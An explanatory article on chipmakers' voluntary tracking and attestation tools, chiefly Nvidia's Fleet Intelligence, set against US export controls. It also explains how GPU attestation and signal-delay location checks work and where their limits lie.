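# Voluntary chip-tracking and attestation tools offered by chipmakers in place of government mandates

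## What are chip governance features, and what does it mean to offer them voluntarily?

A chip governance feature is a function on or around an AI chip that lets someone other than its operator check or limit where the chip is or what it does. Since 2025, members of the US Congress have proposed making such features compulsory for exported chips. Meanwhile, the American chip designer Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre chips. Nvidia presented it as optional in December 2025, then announced in November 2026 that some overseas customers would have to use it. "Voluntary" is therefore a loose term, since it can describe both tools that customers are free to ignore and tools they must run in order to buy chips.

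### Chips, export controls and diversion

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for drawing images and can do many simple calculations at once. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and H200 and AMD's MI325X. Companies that train large models link thousands of these chips together in data centres.

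Governments that want some control over AI development have practical reasons to start with chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three, taken from earlier work. Computing power is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can block a sale. It is quantifiable, because an outsider can in principle count the operations a chip performs. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to detect, restrict and measure.

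The United States has relied on blocking chip sales since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to obtain the computing power for frontier AI, whether for military or civilian use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, decides who gets a licence to ship controlled goods, and checks that exporters comply. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

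How strictly BIS treats a sale depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Exporters must meet several conditions, including testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse exports of more powerful chips. Under its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply a company headquartered in China even if that company's data centre is elsewhere.

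Diversion means moving a lawfully sold chip to a place or user that export rules forbid. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that smugglers often use shell companies in countries the controls do not cover. Bloomberg uncovered one case in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Nobody knows how many chips are diverted in total. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, called it indisputable that diversion to China and other unauthorised countries is happening, but did not estimate the volume.

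A Chinese company can also rent time over the internet on a chip in another country. BIS addressed both routes in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. It also requires a licence to supply chips to data centres, wherever they are, that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) presented the remote-access controls as aligning the rules on renting with those on shipping. The distinction matters for any tracking tool, because a chip may be in its documented location and still be used by a customer whom BIS would have refused.

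### The main features and where they sit

Proposals for governing chips mostly draw on four features:

- Location verification provides evidence, from signal delay or other means, that a chip is within a given area.
- Usage metering counts the work a chip does, so that an outsider can judge, for instance, how large a training run was.
- Expiring licences are digital permits, separate from BIS's export licences, without which a chip stops working.
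- Remote disabling lets someone shut a chip down from a distance by sending it a command.

Location verification and metering only produce information, which somebody then has to act on. Expiring licences and remote disabling restrict the chip itself. Remote disabling works only if a command reaches the chip, so a smuggler may be able to keep it running by disconnecting it from the network. With an expiring licence, the chip stops unless someone renews the licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines these features by describing licences whose renewal depends on the chip reporting its location or activity.

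Each feature can be built into one or more of three layers. The outermost is software on the host server, the ordinary computer that houses the accelerators and runs its own operating system. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that location checks based on signal delay seemed feasible and fairly cheap to build purely in software. A rough form of metering already exists at this layer, since cloud companies log chip-hours and power draw to bill customers and manage their machines. Licence checks and shutdown commands could also run on the host, as they do in much commercial software, but whoever controls the server could try to remove them.

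Firmware is low-level software stored on the device itself, below the operating system. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, so that chips already in use would stop working without an unused licence from a regulator. Firmware could also support metering. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption, which Ansari notes are accessible through firmware interfaces. However, engineers designed these counters for debugging, not to withstand tampering. A disabling command or a requirement to report location could also be implemented in firmware.

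The deepest layer is the silicon, the circuits built into the chip at the factory. A manufacturer cannot add circuits to chips it has already sold, so a new feature at this layer reaches only future products. Proposals include an antenna for satellite positioning, and thousands of security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks a licence and counts down an allowance of use. Ansari estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. The same blocks could also disable the chip by cutting off its essential functions.

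A tool can span more than one of these layers. Fleet Intelligence is host software, but its most trustworthy evidence depends on something built into the chip. The customer installs an agent, a small background program, on the host server. The agent sends telemetry (automatic measurements such as temperature, power use and errors) to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On recent chips it also collects an attestation, which is evidence about the chip's identity and the state of its firmware. Nvidia describes this as a set of measurements that the chip signs using credentials held on the device. The party that checks an attestation and declares it valid or invalid is called the verifier. Nvidia took the technique from confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data and code from a machine's operator while they are in use.

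The Chip Security Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, does not require chip security mechanisms to be built at a particular layer. It defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware and hardware, as well as physical security measures.

### Four steps from optional to compulsory

How much choice a customer has is a separate matter from the technology, and it comes in degrees:

1. The customer may install the tool. It does nothing until the customer chooses to set it up, which makes it an opt-in tool.
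2. The tool is on by default. The customer can switch it off, but has to take the trouble to do so.
3. The seller requires it. This is a condition of sale, and a customer who refuses risks losing supplies or some commercial privilege.
4. The law requires it. This is a mandate, a legal duty to build, install or use the feature, and refusing breaks the law.

The same program can be at any of these steps without a change to its code. When Nvidia first described the software that became Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, it was an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. It would have been on by default if Nvidia had shipped servers with the agent already running and left customers free to delete it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States,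 which made it a condition of sale for them. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department then ordered exporters to use this agent, the law would require it.

A customer with nothing to hide may have good reason to opt in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that accurate location reports would let chip owners show that their chips had not gone to restricted buyers, and so reduce the burden of compliance. A smuggler has reason not to opt in, and the first two steps leave that choice to smugglers as well.

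A tool's position on the scale depends on the customer, so one tool can occupy several positions at once. Nvidia's announcement, for example, covered neoclouds outside the United States but not American ones. Sellers can also apply milder pressure than refusing to sell. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. This condition belongs with the seller's requirements, but a company willing to forgo partner status could presumably have declined the software.

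A measure can be voluntary for the chipmaker but not for its customers. At the first three steps, no law compels Nvidia to act, but a neocloud in Malaysia may have no say. A chipmaker can set conditions only for its own customers, so Nvidia cannot impose them on buyers of AMD's chips. A government mandate can cover every manufacturer, and the state can punish those who ignore it.

A seller can also easily withdraw its own conditions. Legal rules do not always last either. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

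A company may have good commercial reasons to offer a governance feature before any law demands it. Offering one voluntarily may also make a mandate less likely or weaker, an effect called regulatory forestalling. (This differs from legal pre-emption, in which one law overrides another.) Nvidia announced its requirement while Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the bill to reach its final text in December. The timing alone does not establish a motive, particularly as BIS had tightened its own rules less than two weeks before Nvidia's announcement.

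### Who decides, which layer, and who gets the data

Arguments about chip tracking often conflate three questions: who decides whether a feature operates, which layer it sits in, and who receives the data it reports. Whether a feature is in hardware or software doesn't determine whether it is compulsory, or whether its data goes to a government or stays with the customer. For example, the attestation function in Nvidia's recent chips is hardware, and it came to market without any law obliging customers to use it. A government could also require ordinary host software by law.

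Some of the public dispute comes from this mixture. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown, according to TechInformed's summary of Reuters reporting. Those are different powers, because timing a signal to estimate a chip's location doesn't let anyone turn it off. But they pose the same commercial problem for Nvidia, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because either could lose it the trust of overseas customers. Nvidia has said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Because that statement is about the chip itself, it is compatible with Nvidia requiring some customers to run location-checking software on the server beside the chip.

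Where the data goes is perhaps the easiest of the three questions to overlook. Fleet Intelligence sends its telemetry to Nvidia's cloud service, where customers can view their own chips and generate reports. In its November 2026 announcement, Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, so the data passes through both Nvidia and its customer before reaching the regulator.

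If policymakers decide to pursue location verification, CSET recommends a different arrangement, in which the law would require the checks but companies could at first choose their own method while BIS learned what worked. The system CSET considers most robust estimates location from the travel time of signals. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run that system's servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

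## What does Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence do, and who has to use it?

Fleet Intelligence is primarily a maintenance service that helps companies with thousands of accelerators see which ones are overheating, producing errors or standing idle. Nvidia offers it free to owners and operators of its data-centre chips and to their cloud tenants. Its use for compliance came later and relies partly on records that an engineer would want anyway, such as serial numbers and network addresses.

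Nvidia's published documentation describes less location checking than much of the press coverage suggests. It describes a cryptographic check of a chip's identity and firmware, and a site location that the customer can enter. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had also built a location check based on signal delay, but Nvidia's manuals for the service do not mention one.

### The agent and what it sends

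To join, a customer fills in an application, which Nvidia reviews, according to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. The customer then installs the agent on each server that contains GPUs. The last step, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, is to run an enrolment command with a token, a secret code from the service. The server then appears on the dashboard within about five minutes.

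The agent gets much of its data from management software that Nvidia already supplies for its GPUs. According to the notes to the agent's public code (Nvidia, 2026), it collects data on the GPUs' power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, and on the server's processor, disk and network usage. It also reports the server's operating system, driver and firmware versions. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, so the service should show how hard a chip is working but not which model a customer is training on it.

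Nvidia's *Configuration* sets out how often the agent reports by default and how far the server's operator can change this.

| What the agent sends | Default interval | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Health data, such as temperature and errors | 1 minute | Any interval from 1 second to 24 hours; can leave out whole categories of data |
| Inventory of the machine | 1 hour | Any interval of 5 minutes or more; can switch it off |
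| Attestation evidence | 24 hours | Any interval of 5 minutes or more; can switch it off |

Nvidia released the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, modify and reuse it. Customers can check what the agent collects by reading the code or by writing a sample of its output to a file. The release does not include the cloud service Nvidia runs to receive and interpret the data, so outsiders cannot inspect that service in the same way.

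The agent is read-only by design. It cannot change the server's configuration or how a GPU operates, so it cannot slow or stop a chip.

Customers also keep a good deal of control over the agent. Nvidia's *Usage* describes an "unenroll" command, which deletes the agent's credentials and stops it sending data to Nvidia. A customer can also run the agent only for its own monitoring, since Nvidia's *Architecture* describes export to a remote service as optional. These features make sense in a maintenance tool, but if Nvidia wants to use the same software for compliance, it has to rely on contract terms to keep the agent running, or notice when a server stops reporting.

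### The dashboard and the integrity check

Customers see their data on a dashboard hosted on Nvidia's online platform. They can view the whole fleet or a single site, look back at past errors, and receive alerts by email or Slack. An early manual, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, gives a default retention period of 365 days, which customers can change. Nvidia also gathers anonymised fault data across all its customers, which it plans to use in models that predict failures.

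The dashboard also shows the result of the integrity check, which runs daily by default or whenever the customer asks. The agent collects signed measurements from the chip and sends them to a separate Nvidia service for remote attestation. That service compares them with reference values Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia therefore designs the chip, supplies the reference values and acts as the verifier.

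A chip may lack a passing result for reasons other than tampering. Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, part of the technical reference for customers' programmers, lists six possible results: verified, unverified, degraded, pending, unsupported and unknown. At least the last three can describe a chip whose check has not yet been completed.

At general release, attestation worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes up to version 1.9 list no extension to older chips. The rest of the service also supported the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, from general release. Version 1.4 added the still older Ampere generation, which includes the A100, and Ada Lovelace.

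An operator can enrol an H200, and the service will list its serial number, but the chip supplies no signed evidence to back up the entry, so an auditor has to trust software running on the customer's own server. The chip's location still matters because BIS may now license exports of the H200 to China.

### What the service records about location

The main unit of location in Fleet Intelligence is the compute zone, a group of servers that a customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. The customer can name the zone when enrolling a server, and a server without a zone name appears on the dashboard as "Unassigned".

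Each zone has a location that the customer can edit. Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* gives GPS coordinates as an example of the details a user can change. Nvidia's *Update compute zone* shows an administrator how to set a zone's city, country, latitude and longitude with a single command. Neither manual describes a way to check that the coordinates are right.

Nvidia at first let users create zones and assign servers to them by hand on the dashboard. Since versions 1.4.1 and 1.4.2, the agent on the server has provided the assignment instead. But the customer configures the agent, so the assignment still depends on what the customer declares.

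The service holds other clues to a server's location. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* shows that the record for a single server includes GPU serial numbers and the server's public IP address, which identifies its internet connection and often gives a fair idea of the country it is in. Nvidia could compare the address with the declared site, though the manuals do not mention this. The address can also mislead, because the agent can be set to send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that may be somewhere else. Data centres use proxies for ordinary security reasons, so using one would not be suspicious in itself.

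The server's record also has its own location field, with a city, country and coordinates. The technical reference doesn't explain how the service fills it in. It may copy the zone's location, estimate it from the IP address, or do something else. For anyone assessing the tool as evidence, this is probably the most important unexplained detail in the documentation.

Nvidia has also built a way to share these records with third parties. Nvidia's *Reports* describes inventory reports that carry Nvidia's digital signature, and recommends them for regulatory compliance and audits. The inventory data includes each server's location, IP address, GPU serial numbers, enrollment date and latest integrity result. If a customer has removed a server from the service, the report still lists it, with the removal date.

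The signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. A customer therefore can't download a report, change "Malaysia" in a spreadsheet and pass the result off to BIS as the original. But if the customer entered the wrong coordinates before the report was produced, Nvidia would still sign it, and the signature would be valid.

### The location check that Reuters reported

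The idea that Fleet Intelligence can locate a chip by itself comes mostly from a Reuters story of 10 December 2025, which The Standard carried as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The story described software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately but not released it. Customers could choose whether to install it, and it would use the chips' confidential computing functions.

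The software would estimate a chip's location from the time messages take to travel between the customer's computers and Nvidia's servers. Reuters reported that the estimate would be about as precise as those of ordinary internet geolocation services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reported that the feature would probably appear first on Blackwell chips. An Nvidia official said the company was looking at options for Hopper and Ampere, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

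Accounts differ on how much of this Nvidia confirmed. Some versions of the story attributed it to unnamed sources. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that Nvidia had confirmed building the technology. But Nvidia's statement to Tom's Hardware mentioned only monitoring a fleet's health, integrity and inventory, and Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could determine a chip's physical location.

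Nvidia published its own description of the software the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* mentioned the compute zones and took the description as showing that the software could detect where chips were. That seems to read too much into the term "compute zone", which Nvidia had defined as a group of servers enrolled at the same location. The definition describes a way of organising a dashboard, and labelling a zone "Singapore" does not detect where its chips are.

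The 2026 general-release post repeats this definition and describes no delay-based check. The agent's configuration manual has separate timing controls for health data, inventory and attestation, but none for location. The notes to the public code don't list location among the monitored items. Nvidia's product page from when the service was still called "GPU Health" covered inventory, alerts and attestation, but no location check.

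None of this rules out a delay-based check. By default the agent contacts Nvidia's servers every minute, and Nvidia could time those exchanges at its own end without adding a visible setting to the agent. Nvidia may have built the feature and held it back, or offer it only to certain customers. There is firm evidence that the service records locations supplied by customers and attests newer chips, and reasonably good evidence that Nvidia had a working delay-based check in late 2025. There is no public evidence that this check is part of the service that neoclouds will now have to use.

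### From optional to required

In December 2025, when the software was still opt-in, Nvidia ran an early access programme for those who qualified. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, judging by the date that *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives for Nvidia's post. More customers could then use the service, but it was still opt-in, and they had to request access and install the agent themselves. Nvidia's documents describe no period in which the agent was installed and running by default, so the tool appears to have gone straight from opt-in to a condition set by the seller.

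That condition first became public on 6 November 2026, when Tom's Hardware relayed Bloomberg's report on partner status in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg said the aim was to give Nvidia another way to monitor where its accelerators were. Nvidia had not commented when the article appeared, so the account of this stage relies on press reports.

Nvidia's own announcement, on 30 November, went further, applying to all neoclouds outside the United States, not only those seeking partner status. Nvidia also reported that the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It gave no breakdown by country or chip generation, and did not say how many belonged to customers who had enrolled voluntarily.

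The requirement was part of a wider compliance programme. Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after shipment to confirm that products remain where the rules allow. These checks may matter as much as the software, because an inspector can find an empty rack that a dashboard of declared locations would not reveal. Nvidia is also creating a chief compliance officer post, which will report to the chief executive and the board.

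Nvidia announced the programme under some pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress the next day, where lawmakers wanted answers about reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc described the programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

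At least one affected business, International Computer Concepts, was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence. The Illinois company sells Nvidia systems and has a hub in Malaysia. Richard Rudometkin, one of its vice presidents, told Martin that it would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approved for GPUs. He objected to the new BIS rules, which he feared would add another layer of compliance for honest customers in the region.

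### Who remains outside the requirement

The requirement applies only to neoclouds in certain places, and American neoclouds are exempt. Under the usual meaning of "neocloud", it also excludes large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for which renting out AI chips is only part of the business. Nor does it cover companies, universities and government bodies that buy chips for their own use.

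That last group is a significant exception. Chips reached Russia through a pharmaceutical company in India, which is not a neocloud, so Nvidia's announcement would not have required it to install anything. Distributors and server makers can also hold chips for some time before anyone installs an agent, and the chips send no telemetry during that time.

Nvidia did not define "non-US" in its announcement, and the term could refer to the location of a company's headquarters or of its data centre. An American neocloud with servers in Malaysia would be exempt if the term refers to headquarters, but covered if it refers to data centres. Nvidia also did not specify whether a neocloud has to enrol the chips it already owns or only those it buys from now on. This matters because companies in the region have been buying Hopper chips for years.

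The requirement also does little about remote access, because the inventory report has no dedicated field for who is renting a server. Fleet Intelligence's published functions do not include checking tenants' identities either. Nvidia is addressing remote access separately by applying the new BIS remote-access rules worldwide.

### What Nvidia has not disclosed

Nvidia has not published the terms that neoclouds will have to accept, and the requirement's effectiveness depends on several of the missing details, including how often anyone checks a chip's location. The daily integrity check tests a chip's identity and firmware, but nothing in the manuals connects it to a location check. After a server moved, its zone's coordinates could presumably stay the same for months unless the customer updated them or Nvidia noticed a change in the IP address.

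It is also unclear whether neoclouds will be able to control attestation settings as ordinary users can. Operators can currently turn attestation off, and the configuration manual gives a minimum interval between attestations but no maximum. If neoclouds keep that control, one could satisfy the letter of the requirement by installing the agent, but send very little useful evidence. Nvidia could prevent this by specifying the settings in its contracts, but it has not announced that it will.

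Public information about who can see the data is also incomplete. The release notes show that cloud companies and their tenants can each see some of the same alerts. BIS would apparently get its records from the customer during an audit, but Nvidia has not said whether BIS could also request them from Nvidia, or whether Nvidia's compliance staff will check the data for signs of diversion without waiting for an audit.

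When a check fails, the documented result is a changed status on a dashboard. The agent is read-only, so any further action has to come from people. Many failures will have ordinary causes. The release notes mention servers that stopped exporting data because a driver had hung, and an error that appears when a protocol needed for attestation is unavailable. Treating every such fault as suspected smuggling would soon frustrate Nvidia's customers, but ignoring them all could let smuggling go unnoticed. Nvidia could ask for an explanation, send someone to the site, hold back the next shipment or inform BIS. It has not announced which of these it would do, or how long a server can go without reporting before Nvidia acts.

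## How can a chip prove its identity and roughly where it is?

The integrity check in Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to show which chip is responding and what firmware it runs. The delay-based check that Reuters reported times the response, which sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. An export regulator needs both, because a genuine chip could be in any country, and without attestation a fast response could come from any networked machine.

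### Attestation step by step

Attestation uses public-key cryptography. The chip signs messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip. The main example here is Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which Fleet Intelligence uses. A developer set out much of the procedure on Nvidia's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* In full, it has seven steps:

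1. At manufacture, each chip receives its own private key, held in the hardware. Nvidia vouches for the matching public key with a certificate.
2. Whoever wants the check generates a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before, and sends it to the chip.
3. A control processor on the GPU gathers measurements, which are values that describe the firmware and driver in use. If someone alters that code, the values change.
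4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce.
5. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the chip's own up to Nvidia's, checks that none has been revoked, and then checks the signature on the report.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
7. The verifier returns a pass or a fail.

The nonce stops an operator from reusing an old report. Without it, an operator could save a good report, sell the chip, and keep submitting that report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the findings behind each result, includes an entry for whether the nonce in the report matches the one sent to the chip.

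Nvidia publishes the reference values in files called Reference Integrity Manifests, which cover the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. A pass therefore means that the chip's firmware and driver match versions Nvidia released, though those versions may still have security flaws. The verifier also needs to fetch the right files. *GPU Claims* has separate entries for whether it succeeded, and a failed download could leave a good chip without a pass.

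NRAS issues its result as a signed token in a standard format, so a customer can give it to others, who can check that it came from Nvidia. Nvidia says the service itself runs in a protected environment that also supports attestation.

An attestation describes the chip at one moment. Nvidia says that in confidential computing the check typically happens once, at startup, before the customer releases secrets such as the key that decrypts a model. That suits a customer who wants to know whether a machine is safe to use now, but a regulator needs repeated checks, like those in Fleet Intelligence, to know whether a chip is still in place months later.

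### Who can act as the verifier

Several other verifiers exist, but most rely on Nvidia to check the GPU. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, can check an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 or B200 in the same server. For the processor, it supports TDX, Intel's technology for shielding a virtual machine from whoever runs the server. Intel describes the arrangement as two independent verifiers, with its own service checking the processor and Nvidia's NRAS checking the GPU, so the customer still has only Nvidia's judgement on the GPU.

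NRAS can check a GPU's report together with measurements from either TDX or SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. This can verify an AMD processor alongside an Nvidia GPU, but not AMD's own accelerators, such as the MI325X. A regulator that wanted to cover those would need a procedure built on AMD's keys and reference values.

Customers can also run their own verifier, such as Trustee, which releases secrets to a workload only if the evidence meets the customer's policy. However, if they follow Nvidia's setup instructions, Trustee calls NRAS to verify the GPU.

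Nvidia publishes its reference values, and a wiki page of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, explains how anyone can list and download them. A regulator or an auditor could therefore write its own software to check the certificates, signatures and measurements, and run it without asking Nvidia for a verdict. Either would still depend on Nvidia's certificates to know which chips are genuine and on Nvidia's files to know which firmware is acceptable. BIS could probably tolerate that dependence, but a rival government might not.

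### What a passing result leaves out

For export controls, the gaps in a pass matter as much as its contents. It does not show:

- where the chip is. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, in a joint description by Intel and Nvidia of their services, say that Intel's verifies protected environments irrespective of where they are. A chip would pass equally well in Johor or Shenzhen.
- who owns or controls it. The certificate identifies a device, and it stays the same when the device changes hands.
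- what it is working on. The measurements cover firmware and the driver, not the model or the data. A fuller attestation, which also measures the software inside a protected virtual machine, can say something about the workload, but the GPU's report alone cannot.
- how much computing it has done. The result has no running total of operations, so a chip that has been idle for a month looks the same as one that has been training a model.

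According to Nvidia's privacy notice for NRAS, the service also collects IP addresses. But the chip does not sign them, and a proxy can disguise them, as it can in Fleet Intelligence's records.

### From delay to distance

Brass and Aarne first proposed locating AI chips by signal delay in their 2024 report for IAPS. They drew on research into cloud storage, where customers wanted proof that a provider had not moved their data abroad to save money.

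Brass and Aarne preferred signal delay to two more familiar methods. Satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 metres, but the signals are hard to receive inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. The other method matches details such as nearby wifi networks or the machine's IP address to a map. One researcher fooled such a system for less than $120. Signal delay gives a much less precise location, but it relies on the physical limit that no signal travels faster than light.

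The method needs landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). A round trip covers the distance twice, so each millisecond allows at most 100 km between the landmark and the chip. Some of the time goes on computing the reply and can be subtracted:

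distance in km ≤ 100 × (round-trip time − shortest possible processing time), with both times in ms

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply after 12 ms, and the chip needs at least 2 ms to produce one. That leaves at most 10 ms for travel there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 28 ms. Even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. It could still be in Singapore, anywhere in peninsular Malaysia, or in much of Indonesia.

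The verifier has to subtract the shortest possible processing time, not the usual one. If the chip usually takes 6 ms to sign but can do it in 2 ms, a verifier that subtracted 6 ms would put the limit at 600 km. An operator who got the chip to sign at full speed could then be up to 1,000 km away without detection. Subtracting only 2 ms is safe, but any extra computing time then adds to the estimated distance. A chip that took 10 ms to sign would appear to be up to 800 km further away than it was. A signing function with a short, steady running time is therefore very useful.

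The speed is also an assumption. Radio and satellite links can carry signals at nearly 300 km per ms, which would raise the limit in the Singapore example to 1,500 km, still too short to reach China. Brass and Aarne note that no adversary can beat this higher speed, but that the larger circles it produces would cause trouble for honest users. After moderate experimentation with real network delays, they thought chips in permitted places might fail to reply quickly enough in more than half of cases.

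The margin is much tighter near a border. If a data centre is 150 km from a country that the controls cover and has a landmark next door, the landmark must receive the reply within 1.5 ms, after subtracting processing time, to rule out the other side of the border. That 1.5 ms has to cover every delay in the cables, switches and firewalls between the two machines. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group and a location-technology company that support the bill, notes that congestion can hold up a packet of data for a few milliseconds. A 3 ms delay would be harmless in Singapore, where it would only widen the circle from 1,000 km to 1,300 km, but near the border it would be twice the time allowed.

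Several real sites are about this close. Brass and Aarne cite Gdansk in Poland, which is roughly 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so the margin would be only 1 ms. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, which would allow a margin of 6 ms.

### Quick replies and slow replies

The reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark, but not a minimum. The operator can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it on a detour, but cannot make it arrive before light could have covered the distance. A 12 ms reply therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of Singapore whatever the operator does. A 60 ms reply, with the same processing time, only puts it within 5,800 km, so the chip could be in Shenzhen or in the building next to the landmark.

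Slow replies are also common when nobody is cheating. Brass and Aarne report that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, almost the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. At 100 km per ms, a 356 ms delay allows for a distance of 35,600 km. That is further than the distance between any two places on Earth, so the delay doesn't rule out any location.

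A practical approach is to set a time limit for replies from each site. A chip passes if its reply arrives within the limit. If the reply is late, the regulator cannot rule out a forbidden location and has to find out more. A late reply is a reason for an inspection, but it is not evidence of smuggling. A later IAPS document on implementing the scheme recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern.

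Accounts of the method differ on whether an operator can make a chip look closer than it is. ASF and GeoComply call this physically impossible. Brass and Aarne warn that private high-speed fibre could make it possible, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026) later give the same warning in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The disagreement mostly comes from two different uses of the same measurement.

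The first is the strict limit in the formula above, which already assumes a perfectly straight cable with no hold-ups, so private fibre cannot beat it. The second is a best estimate of where the chip is, based on usual internet delays in that region. Landmarks can measure these delays by timing signals to each other over known distances. The IAPS document suggests a curve that about 95 per cent of those observations fit. This estimate gives much smaller circles, but it can be wrong. If the usual delay for 300 km is 8 ms, a chip with an unusually direct cable could reply in 8 ms from further away.

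An estimate is also easier to shift by adding delay. Brass and Aarne cite work by Gill and colleagues from 2010, in which added delays moved an estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. Added delay can only widen a strict limit, so a regulator that wants to rule out a particular country should use the strict limit where the geography allows. Near a border, it may have to use the estimate.

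### Why the chip has to sign the timed reply

An ordinary ping shows only that some machine at an address replied. An operator with a chip in Shenzhen could use a computer in Singapore to answer the landmark, and the fast reply would make the chip appear to be near Singapore. Requiring the chip to sign a fresh nonce prevents this. The computer in Singapore doesn't have the chip's private key, so it has to send the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signed answer, a round trip of at least 26 ms.

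The chip has to sign its reply while the landmark is timing the exchange. If the chip proved its identity once and the host server then answered plain pings, the timing would locate the host, and the chip could be elsewhere. This is a practical concern because most accelerators cannot run the whole procedure themselves. According to the IAPS document, the server's main processor handles the communication and should pass on only messages that the accelerator has signed. Some newer products put the two kinds of processor together, which limits how far apart they can be.

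These checks also depend on the private key staying in the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could extract it. They propose identifying GPUs by small physical differences between them instead. In small tests, they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips this way.

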